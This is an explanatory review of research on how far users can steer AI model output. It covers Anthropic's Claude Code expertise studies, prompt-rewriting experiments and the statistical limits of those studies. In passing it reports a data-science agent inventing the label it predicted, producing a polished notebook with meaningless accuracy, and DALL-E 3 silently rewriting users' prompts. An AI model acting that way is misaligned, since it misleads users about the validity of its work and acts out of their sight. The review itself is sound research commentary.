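# How much control users have over the output of AI models

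## What does it mean to steer a model, and how can it be measured?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people use them to draft letters, analyse data, write software and look things up. The output depends partly on the user and partly on the model. Steering is what the user does to get the intended output, through requests, corrections, choices and edits. It is hard to tell from the output alone how much control the user had, because a text can be fluent and useful without being what the user had in mind.

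Most steering starts with the request, or prompt. Users can add context to it, such as a contract to summarize or a sample of their own writing. They can correct the answer, ask for several versions and choose one, or revise the draft by hand (post-editing). Some models also work as agents, using tools to carry out a task in many steps between instructions from the user. The user can approve or refuse single actions, such as deleting a file. However, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) points out that current interfaces make it easy to waive those approvals.

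For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, measured how often people do these things. It had a model check 9,830 conversations from one week in January for eleven kinds of skilled behaviour. In 85.7% of them, the user built on earlier answers instead of taking the first one and moving on. Users clarified their goal in about half and gave examples of good output in around 41%, according to Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index*. The 85.7% figure is somewhat inflated because the sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so it left out those where the user took the first answer and stopped.

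Directing a model and checking its work are also different acts. When users in that sample had Claude make a document, an app or a piece of code, they specified a format 14.5 percentage points more often than in other conversations, but pointed out missing context 5.2 points less often. They may have checked the work elsewhere, for example by running the code. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) describes a similar pattern among people writing with CoAuthor, an assistant that suggests text. They used an instruction box to adjust tone, structure and intent, but tended to oversee individual suggestions poorly. The split is wider with agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, and attributes to the user about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of the decisions on how to do it.

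### Why a model has habits of its own

When a request leaves details open, the model fills them in with defaults it learned in training. Someone who asks for "a short poem about autumn", for example, hasn't specified the metre, the mood or whether it should rhyme. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, from which it picks up common patterns. They then tune it on human preferences by having people compare candidate answers and adjusting the model to make the preferred kind more likely. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) traces ChatGPT's recognizable tone to this second stage.

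In a small demonstration, they also gave ChatGPT their own paper and asked for an abstract without stating any preferences. The result was well written and usable, but it was too long for their taste, wordy in places, and omitted the type of model they had built. They then asked for an abstract in plain language, with a limit of 150 words and a list of points to cover. The new version was closer to what they would have written.

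### Quality, fit and difference

The first of those abstracts was good, but it was not what its users wanted. Studies of AI assistance often fail to separate quality, fit with the user's intention, and difference from other people's output. A chatbot's cover letter may be clear and free of errors but emphasize the very job that the applicant hoped to pass over quickly. It may also closely resemble the letters of fifty other applicants who used the same chatbot, which none of them can see from their own copy. One of these measures can improve while another gets worse. Castro and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which access to AI made short stories more creative but also more alike.

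Even quality has to be measured carefully. Ma and colleagues asked 20 professionals to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company, using data with no record of who had left. Without guidance, the AI agent tended to invent that record from the same columns it then used to make predictions. The finished notebook looked complete and reported accuracy of around 90% or more, but that figure was meaningless because the record was invented. Eleven of the 15 notebooks with a trained model had this flaw, so the team scored completeness and validity separately.

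Fit is harder to score, because a researcher rarely knows what the user wanted. It also matters whether the model could have produced the desired thing at all. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, split the shortfall in two:

best imaginable output − output obtained = (best imaginable − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − output obtained)

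Each term stands for the value of that output to the user. The first bracket is a limit on the model's range. The second concerns steerability, which is how reliably the model can be moved to a stated goal. Both matter, because a model that could produce only one picture would be perfectly steerable in this sense but almost useless.

To isolate the second bracket, the study showed people an image that a model had already generated and asked them to reproduce it with the same model in five attempts. The goal was therefore known, and the model could produce it. Across ten image models and 554 goal images, separate raters found the attempts unsatisfactory 60% of the time. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if people made no progress. Rewriting the first prompt without knowledge of the goal achieved more than half of the human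 improvement, which casts doubt on the idea that people were homing in on the goal. The image models are now old, and newer ones may well do better. A smaller test with language models gave similar results.

### A simple model of responsiveness

A toy formula helps to keep quality and control apart. It is purely an illustration, and it comes from no study:

output = (1 − r) × model default + r × user's intention

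Here r is responsiveness, the share of a change in the user's intention that appears in the output. At r = 1 the user has full control, and at r = 0 every user gets the default. Suppose two people each want an opinion piece on a new tax, and we score the stance of a text from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly in favour). The model's default is 55 and r is 0.4. The supporter intends 90 and gets 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 90 = 69, while the opponent intends 20 and gets 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 20 = 41. The 70-point gap between their intentions shrinks to 28 points in the output.

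Both texts may still be better written than what their users would have produced alone. If graders would give each user's unaided draft 5 out of 10 and the assisted one 8, quality has risen by 3 points for both, but each text is 21 points from the stance its user intended. A third user who intends 60 gets 57 and probably won't notice the difference. Low responsiveness is easiest to miss for people whose views are already near the default.

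Castro and colleagues derive a weighted average of the same shape from assumptions about how a user and a model exchange information. In their model the AI knows how preferences spread across the population, receives an imprecise message from the user and returns its best guess. The weight on the message, which plays the part of r, is

σ_A² / (σ_A² + σ_U²)

where σ_A² is the variance of preferences that the AI expects and σ_U² is the variance, or imprecision, of the message. If the message is one and a half times as variable as the population, the weight is 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4. To raise it to 0.8, the user would have to make the message six times less variable.

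Explaining what you want to an AI takes effort, and in one model of user behavior, people weigh that effort against the mismatch between the default output and their tastes. Users with common tastes accept the default, those with rarer tastes explain their preferences at some length, and those with the rarest tastes give up on the AI and do the work alone. The users who end up with the largest mismatch are those whose tastes are just close enough to the default that they settle for it. Responsiveness therefore depends partly on how much users choose to explain, and a low value doesn't necessarily mean that the AI follows instructions poorly.

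Both versions are greatly simplified. A real text varies in many ways at once, and formal measures of steering error must also count changes that nobody requested. The user's intention can also change. The model's answer may shift it through anchoring, in which a first number or answer pulls a later judgement towards it. One data scientist told Ma and colleagues, "If you start with the AI, you keep relying on it."

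### What the user brings

Some people may steer models better than others, and researchers have used several traits to explain why. Domain expertise is knowledge of the task's subject, not of AI tools. Prompting skill is the ability to write requests that get the intended result. Tenure is how long someone has used a given AI product. An accountant who has never written Python but can say exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce has domain expertise, but may lack prompting skill or tenure.

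Domain expertise and skill with AI are hard to measure separately. Anthropic had a model rate the domain expertise of Claude Code users from their transcripts, partly by how precisely they framed their directions, which sounds a lot like prompting skill. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) rated skill with AI without measuring knowledge of the subject, but a person who challenges an answer may do so because they know the field. How long someone has used AI is easier to record but is a doubtful measure of ability. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) cites earlier work in which usage did not directly predict AI literacy, as well as doubts about people's ratings of their own prompting. It instead used a short test in which participants read a fictional scenario and wrote an instruction for an AI assistant. A panel of models then scored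 the instructions.

A few studies do measure the traits separately. *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) recorded domain knowledge and AI literacy separately and compared groups on 20 measures. Only the rate at which people identified appliances differed significantly, and AI literacy accounted for the difference. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one such result would be expected by chance. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) provides firmer evidence from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. The ability to work with AI was distinct from the ability to solve problems alone. People who were better at inferring what others know did better with AI, but not when working alone.

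### Four kinds of evidence

Usage logs record what enormous numbers of people do, but rarely what they wanted. Potts and Sudhof, who had models annotate almost 27,000 ChatGPT conversations, describe a failure they call the silent mismatch, in which the answer addresses a different goal from the user's but is plausible enough that nobody objects. In a log, this can look just like success. Comparisons based on logs can also mislead, because users differ in ways that nobody recorded. Anthropic's Economic Index report on learning curves (2026) defined long-tenure users as those who had signed up at least six months earlier, and found their conversations about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as assessed by Claude. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrow tasks, and about 4 after further controls for the model, the type of use and the country. Practice may explain the gap,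 but early adopters are an unusual group, and people who signed up, got poor results and left are missing from the data.

A randomized experiment deals with that problem by randomly assigning who gets the AI, or which version of it. The groups are then alike on average, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the assignment. Researchers can also give participants a goal and measure how well the output fits it. But they cannot randomly assign a person's background, such as ten years of experience as an accountant. Experiments also tend to use short, bounded tasks, as Ma and colleagues observe, and results from half an hour in a laboratory may be a poor guide to a month-long project.

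Another approach compares a person's assisted work with their unassisted work, which removes stable differences between people. Riedl and Weidmann used it to report that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, raised performance by 29 percentage points, but their scores measure quality rather than how well the output fits the user's intention. Measuring fit this way requires treating the unassisted work as the intention. Castro and colleagues do this by defining a user's preference as what the user would have produced alone. That definition works for a researcher writing an abstract, but not for someone who cannot do the task at all or who only finds out what they think while writing.

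Only a comparison across users can reveal homogenization, in which different people's outputs become more alike, because the supporter and the opponent of the tax each see only their own text. Researchers also compare experts with novices on the same task, though the groups may differ in more than expertise. In Ma and colleagues' sample, people with more expertise also trusted AI more (a correlation of 0.51), which makes the effects of expertise and trust hard to separate.

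That study also provides an example of an effect size, a difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. After the task, the researchers asked participants about the model they had just built. Experts earned 51% of the available points on average and novices 22%. Cohen's d divides this difference of 29 percentage points by the standard deviation within the groups, here about 33 points, and the team reports d = 0.86. Hedges' g, which corrects d for small samples, would be about 0.82. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these labels arbitrary and notes that an effect of 0.1 on suicide rates would matter a great deal. An effect size is easier to picture as a probability. If both groups follow a bell curve with equal spread, a random member of the higher group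 scores higher than a random member of the lower one 56% of the time at d = 0.2, 64% at 0.5 and 71% at 0.8.

The d of 0.86 therefore counts as large, but it is based on 18 people, and the standard deviation was 44 points among experts, three of whom scored zero, and 21 among novices. When standard deviations differ like this, Lakens recommends Glass's delta, which divides the difference between the groups by the standard deviation of only one of them. The 29-point difference then gives 0.66 using the experts' standard deviation or 1.38 using the novices'. A standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval for d between roughly −0.1 and 1.8, so the result is consistent with anything from no difference to a very large one.

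## Do people who know their subject get more from the same model?

People who know their subject probably do get more from the same model. The largest study of the question, by Anthropic, covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Sessions in which the user seemed to know the subject met a strict standard of success about twice as often as those in which the user seemed to be a novice. This evidence is weaker than the study's size suggests, because a model judged both the user's knowledge and the session's success from the same transcripts. In a smaller study that tested people's knowledge separately, those who knew more also did better. Another study found no such advantage when people used an agent on a task with all its requirements spelled out.

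### How a model rated the users

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate the user's expertise in each session on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating took into account how precise the user's directions were, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or the other way around. It applies only to the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner.

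The model also rated whether users had done what they set out to do, choosing between success, partial success, failure and no clear goal. Anthropic left the last group (7.7% of sessions) out of the comparison. Because these ratings can be too generous, further classifiers graded the evidence for them. "Verified success" required a success rating plus at least one piece of hard evidence in the transcript, such as a passing test suite, a commit (a saved change to the code) that matched the work, or the user's explicit confirmation. Sessions counted as having hit trouble if they scored high on a separate measure of errors, failed tests, repeated attempts and complaints.

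| Outcome | Novice | Higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate to expert) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate to expert) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate to expert) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

"Abandoned" here means that the session failed and produced no code. Most of the difference is between novices and intermediates, and Anthropic concludes that a working grasp of a subject brings most of the benefit. The low rates of verified success don't mean that experts usually failed, because a session can succeed without leaving a commit or a passing test, as when someone only wants to know how a piece of code works.

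Experts hit trouble less often and on harder problems, so their recovery rates are difficult to compare with those of other users. The estimated value of a troubled session, which Anthropic uses as a rough guide to its complexity, roughly doubled from the lowest level of expertise to the highest. Anthropic suggests that this may explain part of the gap in recovery. But harder problems should make recovery less likely, so the difference in difficulty alone would make the experts' advantage look smaller than it is.

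Experts also get more work from each instruction. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of that gap seems to come from what experts work on and which model they use. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale added 9% to the actions and 13% to the output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, this compounds to about 1.4 times the actions and 1.6 times the words, compared with 2.4 and 5.3 times without those controls.

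### Who decides what

Anthropic had a classifier list every meaningful decision in a session and attribute each to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions cover which files to change, what code to write, which language to use and which commands to run. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. For example, a lawyer who wants a script to flag contracts with missing clauses will decide which clauses matter and will probably leave the choice of programming language to Claude.

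These percentages give every decision equal weight. The choice of programming language hardly matters for a script that someone runs once, but it can be expensive to reverse in a product that a company maintains for years. The percentages also don't show whether the user noticed Claude making a choice, so a user may make most of the planning decisions and still be surprised by the result.

The number of actions per prompt is an even poorer guide to control. It rises with the user's expertise, but it was highest, at about 16, in sessions where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. It was about eight in sessions where users made more than 80% of the execution decisions. A long run of actions can therefore follow an expert's precise instruction or a vague one that leaves the plan to Claude.

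### Does it help to be a programmer?

Anthropic could infer the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions, from clues such as file names, documents and vocabulary. Its classifier was told not to treat coding as evidence of a coding job, so a lawyer writing a contract script counts as a lawyer. People in software-related occupations reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for everyone else. In sessions that added or changed code, the rates were 34% and 29% for verified success, and 89% and 88% for at least partial success. Each of the ten largest occupations came within seven percentage points of the software group.

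Managers did slightly better than software workers on verified success. They may direct an agent well because they are used to delegating. They may also be more likely to say when they got what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

Anthropic takes the small gaps to mean that coding agents make a coding background less relevant. This is plausible for the tasks these people chose, but lawyers who use Claude Code are not typical lawyers, and they may pick tasks that suit a beginner. The five-point gap in code-producing sessions also stayed the same over the seven months, while both groups' success rates rose. One might expect the gap to have narrowed if better models were steadily making a coding background less useful.

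### Do long-time users do better?

Users might also bring experience with AI, not just subject knowledge. As noted earlier, Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index report, which used conversations from one week in February, put the success rate of long-time users about 5 percentage points higher.

Part of this gap comes from what people ask for. Users' average tenure was longest for tasks such as AI research and startup fundraising, and shortest for tasks such as writing haikus and checking sports scores. Within narrow groups of requests, such as financial analysis and valuation of specific companies, the gap was about 3 points, and the further controls raised it to about 4. If that small rise isn't noise, long-time users were more often in situations where success was less common.

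Long-time users were also more likely to refine a piece of work over several exchanges and less likely to hand over a whole task with minimal back-and-forth. Their prompts were more sophisticated. For each additional year since a user signed up, understanding their prompts required almost one more year of schooling. These patterns fit the idea that people learn to use the model well.

But the study compares different people in the same week and doesn't follow anyone over time. Suppose 100 people sign up, and half succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%, for an average of 70%. Six months later, 40 of the more successful half still use the product, but only 20 of the others do. The average among those who remain is now 73%, although nobody has improved. This three-point increase is as large as the gap Anthropic found within tasks. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, but controlling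 for the task or the country cannot correct for the effect of people leaving.

### Sophisticated prompts and sophisticated answers

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, January 2026) drew on a million conversations from November 2025. It used Claude to estimate how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand the user's prompts and Claude's responses. The average estimates for prompts and responses were closely correlated, at 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 US states. The report suggests that how people prompt the model determines how effective it can be, but the correlation may not be direct evidence that skilled users get better answers.

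The correlation doesn't show that, because it concerns reading level, not quality. A question about contract law uses harder words than a request for a pancake recipe, and so does its answer. Prompts and responses both averaged 13.8 years of schooling in software conversations, compared with 9.1 and 9.4 years in conversations about managing everyday life. A country where many people use Claude for programming will therefore score high on both measures, even if rewording a prompt would make no difference to the answer.

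Averaging can also make a weak relationship look strong. In an invented example, the two scores for a conversation share a country-level component with a variance of 1, and each score also has its own unrelated component with a variance of 9. Across individual conversations, the correlation is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If we average 1,000 conversations per country, the variance of the unrelated components shrinks to 9/1,000 and the correlation rises to 1/1.009, or about 0.99. A correlation between countries is therefore weak evidence of what happens when one person writes a better prompt.

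In the same report, countries whose prompts needed more schooling had lower success rates. US states showed the opposite relationship, but it was no longer statistically significant once Appel and colleagues controlled for other features of use. Across tasks, Claude judged 66% of college-level work successful, compared with 70% of work that needed less than a high school education. This is probably because people with more education bring harder problems. To separate the effect of wording from that of the problem, researchers have to vary the request while keeping the task fixed.

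### What the controls can and cannot rule out

The main problem with the expertise study is that both ratings came from the same transcript. The same user may look less competent in a session that goes badly than in one that goes well. For instance, Claude may correct them more, and being corrected is one of the signs of a novice.

A rater influenced by how sessions turned out could create a large gap between novices and everyone else, even if the user's knowledge had no effect. In a hypothetical set of 100 successful and 100 failed sessions, such a rater might label the user a novice in 15 of the successful sessions and 30 of the failed ones. Novices would then appear to succeed in 15 of 45 sessions, or 33%, and everyone else in 85 of 155, or 55%. Nothing suggests that Claude's ratings were this skewed, but none of the controls would reveal it if they were.

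The measures of expertise and success also overlap in a more mechanical way. Expertise ratings depend partly on what users ask Claude to verify, and a passing test suite counts as hard evidence of success. Someone who asks Claude to run the tests could score higher on both, even if their code is no better than that of someone who didn't ask. This can't fully explain the results, because the 14-point gap in at least partial success doesn't depend on hard evidence. A better test would rate expertise from the opening request alone, before anything had gone right or wrong.

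Anthropic checked some of its classifiers against other records. For example, automatically recorded data showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that a classifier labelled as creating or changing code. This supports the labels for the kind of work, but ratings of expertise are much harder to verify. Anthropic also found that its classifiers agreed with a stronger reference model in most sessions, though two models can share a bias. It considers many sessions too long and complex for people to label reliably.

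The controls deal best with the choice of task. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and separated software workers from others. This makes it less likely that experts succeed merely because they pick easier work, although a model also estimated the value of the work. Anthropic says the controls only partially address the worry. They don't cover traits such as general reasoning ability or patience, which could help people both learn a subject and direct an agent. Users also decide which problems to bring, and in its summary of the January report, Anthropic (2026) notes that people bring Claude tasks they are more confident will work.

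Missing users and sessions can also distort results, and *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public dataset of coding sessions, shows by how much. A model gave its sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. If 30% of all sessions had been abandoned and were missing from the data, and each scored zero, the true average would be 51.2. In Anthropic's expertise study, unlike its tenure study, missing users may hide part of the experts' advantage, because novices who quit after one failure don't add the later failures they would have had if they had continued.

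Finally, Anthropic sells Claude, and used Claude to judge how well Claude had done. If its ratings were equally generous for everyone, the comparison between novices and experts would still hold, but they might be more generous when the user sounds knowledgeable. Outsiders cannot check this because the transcripts are private, and to protect users, even Anthropic's researchers don't read them individually. Anthropic acknowledges many of these limits, but still writes that "success is determined by how well a person understands the problem", which is a stronger claim than this kind of comparison can support.

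### Tests that measured knowledge separately

A more convincing design tests what people know before judging what they produce. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) did this with 100 university students. Each took a computer science test and a reasoning test, wrote an essay, and built or extended three small web applications by describing them to Claude Sonnet 4, without ever seeing the code. A member of the team then graded the applications without knowing who had made them.

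Students who knew more computer science built better applications. The correlation was 0.39, so knowledge accounted for about 15% of the variation in results. Knowledge still mattered after adjustment for general reasoning ability, although the correlation fell to 0.28. Writing skill had a correlation of 0.29 with application quality, which fell to 0.19 after the same adjustment and was no longer statistically significant.

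This supports the general claim about expertise but complicates the claim that a coding background no longer matters. The code was hidden, so the students couldn't use their training to repair it. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computer science may teach people to break a problem into parts and specify what a program should do. Both skills would help with planning as well as coding. For someone building software, knowing the subject includes some knowledge of computing.

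Students who used language models more frequently tended to do slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.26. They also tended to write weaker essays, so poor writers may turn to AI more. The analysis was exploratory, and how often people use models isn't the same as how long they have been using them, but the result is a reason not to assume that people get better at this with practice.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), a randomized experiment, found a different result for subject knowledge. In it, 54 computer science students took a quiz on web development and built a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. Others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. Among the chatbot users, students with higher quiz scores built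 games that met more of the requirements. Among the agent users, quiz scores made no detectable difference, and nearly everyone did well.

The task may explain why. Balepur and colleagues gave students a complete list of what the game had to do, and some of them pasted text into their prompts. The researchers had in effect already made most of the planning decisions. Thorgeirsson's students explored sample applications and had to describe what they wanted in their own words, which left more room for knowledge to help. Because scores were high overall, any difference between strong and weak students would also be hard to detect. Knowledge of web development still predicted how well students understood their finished code with either tool, so a novice could get a working game from the agent without being able to explain it.

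### Evidence from working developers

RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarizes a study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago of professional developers who use Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Developers with 6.6 more years of work experience accepted the agent's code at a 6% higher rate, even compared with people of similar role and seniority in the same sector. According to LeadDev, more experienced developers were also more likely to ask the agent to explain code or draw up a plan rather than write code.

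Years of work experience are a cleaner measure of expertise than Anthropic's rating because they don't depend on how a session turned out. But acceptance is a weaker measure of the result. Experienced developers may get better code because they ask for it better, or they may recognize good code sooner. With an older kind of tool, which suggests how to complete a line as the programmer types, less experienced programmers accepted more of the suggestions.

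Committed code isn't necessarily good code, as the SWE-chat data show. The dataset contains almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to make their logs public. They committed about 59% of the code that agents wrote. In sessions where the agent wrote practically all the committed code, developers committed 65% of what it wrote, but that code introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all the committed code. Anthropic counted commits among its hard evidence of success, but a commit shows only that the user was willing to keep the work, and the user may have missed a flaw.

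The most common type of user in the SWE-chat sessions was what Baumann and colleagues call an expert nitpicker, who has a stable goal and keeps correcting the agent's output. But SWE-chat mainly compares sessions by how much of the code the agent wrote, not by whether the user was an expert or a novice, so these comparisons neither confirm nor contradict Anthropic's figures on expertise. Since the data are public, other researchers could rate the expertise shown in the opening requests and test whether those ratings predict what developers commit.

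Other usage figures reflect volume more than skill. According to Gergely in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, the median Cursor user generates about 700 lines of code a week and the user at the 90th percentile nearly 9,000. Cursor compares "power users" with users in the middle, but it sorts them by how much text the agent processes for them, so a novice who keeps asking it to fix the same bug without success could rank quite high.

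Experts probably do better partly because they can tell the model things it has no way of knowing. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how coding agents spread on GitHub, describes earlier research that observed 19 developers using Cursor. The main obstacle was the agent's lack of project-specific knowledge, including things developers knew but had never written down. Supplying that knowledge improved the results. Developers who split a task into parts also did better than those who handed it over whole.

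Knowledge of the subject may matter less as models and working practices change. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company's hiring managers now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement, relative to technical domain expertise and implementation. The finding covers what managers at one AI company look for, and doesn't show which employees get the best work out of Claude.

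Deep knowledge of a subject is not always enough either. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports on a very small industrial trial in which developers tried robotics tasks with and without an agent on two separate days. On the second day, the developer with the most AI experience finished just one task with the agent, and the others, including the most experienced robotics engineer, finished none. All of them completed tasks without AI. By then, the developers' complaints about the agent had shifted from its errors to the difficulty of explaining the task to it.

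## How much depends on how the request is written?

The way a request is written matters most when the user wants something specific that the model couldn't guess. In an experiment where almost 1,900 people tried to copy a picture, changes in their prompts accounted for nearly half of the improvement that came with a better image model. When other people designed a logo, a task with many acceptable results, the share was about 7%. Much of the benefit of a good request seems to come from the information in it, such as a detail of a symptom or a rule that a program must follow. Stock phrases such as "You are a world-class essayist" also affect the output, but they contain no information about what a particular user wants.

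### Separating the model from the prompt

People write different prompts for a better model, so a before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the prompts. Jahani, Holtz and colleagues separated the two effects in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. In December 2023, they showed each participant one of 15 pictures and asked them to reproduce it by typing descriptions. Participants had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts, and the top fifth earned a bonus. The researchers randomly assigned each person to OpenAI's image model DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a language model that secretly rewrote their prompts. The final sample was 1,893 people.

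To score a prompt, the team generated ten pictures from it and averaged their similarity to the target. A neural network called CLIP turned each picture into a list of numbers, and the score measured how closely two lists matched, with 1 being a perfect match. People using DALL-E 3 without prompt rewriting scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, a small difference of about 0.19 standard deviations. The DALL-E 3 users' prompts were also 24% longer, with the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words were probably not padding.

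The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3. Those users had never seen the newer model, so any improvement had to come from the model itself. The rest of the gain was the difference between these old prompts and the ones that DALL-E 3 users had written, with both sets running on DALL-E 3:

total gain = (old prompts on new model − old prompts on old model) + (new prompts on new model − old prompts on new model)

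The model accounted for 0.0084 of the gain, or 51%, and the prompts for 0.0079, or 48%. The estimate for the prompts is imprecise. Its p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, or about 6% to 90% of the total gain.

The split between user and model also depends on which change we count first. When the team ran the DALL-E 3 users' prompts on DALL-E 2, those prompts did no better than the old ones. If we counted the change in prompts first, we would credit almost all of the gain to the model. The longer prompts helped only with a model that could use the extra detail, so crediting half of the gain to the user is somewhat arbitrary.

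Prompting accounted for half of the gain from one upgrade, not half of the quality of the pictures. The title of MIT Sloan's *Study: Generative AI results depend on user prompts as much as models* doesn't make that distinction. In the same article, Holtz says that the best prompters were people who could express ideas clearly in everyday language, not software engineers.

In mid-2025, the team repeated the experiment with 1,857 people who designed a logo from a short brief. One brief was for a family brewery in Vermont and required a pine tree, hops and barley. DALL-E 3 users again wrote prompts about 25% longer, but this time the longer prompts made little difference. The model accounted for 92.7% of the gain and the prompts for a statistically insignificant 7.2%.

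However, the logo experiment measured the quality of the logos rather than how much control participants had over them. A language model compared pairs of logos and chose the one that better met the client's brief, but nobody asked the participants what they had wanted to make. Someone who wanted a plain woodcut of a pine tree and got a glossy cartoon could still have scored well. The 7% is therefore some evidence that people can get a good logo without adapting their prompts much, but not that they can get the logo they had in mind.

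### When a model rewrites the request

By default, DALL-E 3 passed each prompt to GPT-4, a language model, which typically added detail or restructured the text before the image model received it. Users didn't see the rewriting. For the version without rewriting, Jahani and colleagues added a hidden instruction to leave the prompt unchanged, which prevented most but not all of the rewriting.

In the copying task, rewriting cut DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 by 58%, from 0.0164 to 0.0069. The added details often conflicted with the target picture. For example, if the target shows only a red chair against a white wall, adding a plant and afternoon sunlight to the user's request makes the copy worse. Hidden rewriting probably also makes it harder to learn from a failed attempt, since the user can't tell which words produced the picture.

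In the logo task, rewriting made no detectable difference (an estimated 3% improvement, with a confidence interval from −6% to 12%). Extra detail may do little harm when the user has left the details open, but the rewriter cannot reliably detect whether the user has done so.

### Can people learn to write better requests?

Participants in the image experiments had no lessons and adapted their prompts by trial and error. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (2024), Ma, Shen and colleagues tested whether teaching helps, and what to teach. They showed 30 novices how a small application behaved and asked them to write a prompt that would reproduce it. The applications included a travel adviser that asked follow-up questions and started its answers with a one-line summary, and a customized game of tic-tac-toe. Each participant's score was the average of the percentage of the application's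 requirements that the prompt stated correctly and the percentage of its features that appeared when GPT-4o followed the prompt.

Half of the participants then spent 40 minutes with a tutoring program that pointed out requirements they had missed or got wrong. For example, someone who wrote only "Use keys to move pieces" for a game of Tetris might see a version in which the pieces could also move up. The others watched a 20-minute video on general prompting techniques, such as giving the model a persona, and practised with ChatGPT. The average score rose from 21.9% to 40.9% in the group that practised stating requirements. In the other group, it started at 24.8% and rose by less than one percentage point.

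The scoring favoured the requirements group because half of the score measured exactly what the tutor taught. But the quality of GPT-4o's output also rose in that group, by 12.7 points. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only 15 people. The participants could also see examples of the finished application, whereas people with their own projects often have to work out what they want first.

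After the training, participants left out fewer requirements (3.2 each, down from 5.6) but described slightly more of them inaccurately (0.7 each, up from 0.5). Prompts with more omissions tended to produce worse output (correlation −0.49), while the number of inaccurate requirements had almost no correlation with output quality (0.05). Ma and colleagues conclude that models can correct inaccurate requirements but struggle to fill in missing ones. That may be right, but there were so few inaccurate requirements that their effect would be hard to detect.

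The study also tested a popular tool that rewrites prompts automatically. The tool added some requirements that many users would want, such as a message when a game ends in a tie. But 51 prompts lacked the unusual rule that the game should cross out the winning cells, and the tool didn't add it to any of them. With the tool's help, the group that had watched the video gained 7.3 points, well short of the 19.1 points the other group gained without it.

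Results from a course for professionals are harder to interpret. For *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering*, Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 29 science journalists in Switzerland a two-hour course on techniques such as showing the model examples, asking it to reason in steps and refining a prompt over several attempts. Before and after the course, each journalist used ChatGPT-3.5 to write a short social media post about a research article. Half wrote first about psychiatric hospitalization and then about gun violence, and the others did the reverse. Experts who didn't know which posts came after the course scored them, deducting points for errors and adding points for depth.

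| Article | Average score before the course | Average score after the course |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric hospitalization | −1.31 | −0.69 |
| Gun violence | 0.13 | −0.62 |

Posts about hospitalization improved, but those about gun violence got worse. Bashardoust and colleagues call both changes non-significant in the text, but one of their tables lists p-values below 0.05. They suggest that the course may have suited the more clinical article, or that ChatGPT may have become vaguer when people kept refining prompts on a sensitive subject.

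A simpler explanation is that one group happened to be better at the task. Different people wrote the "before" and "after" posts about each article, and those who started with gun violence scored higher than the others on both articles (0.13 against −0.62 on gun violence, and −0.69 against −1.31 on hospitalization). A difference in ability would produce this pattern even if the course had no effect. Averaged over the two articles, the change was close to zero.

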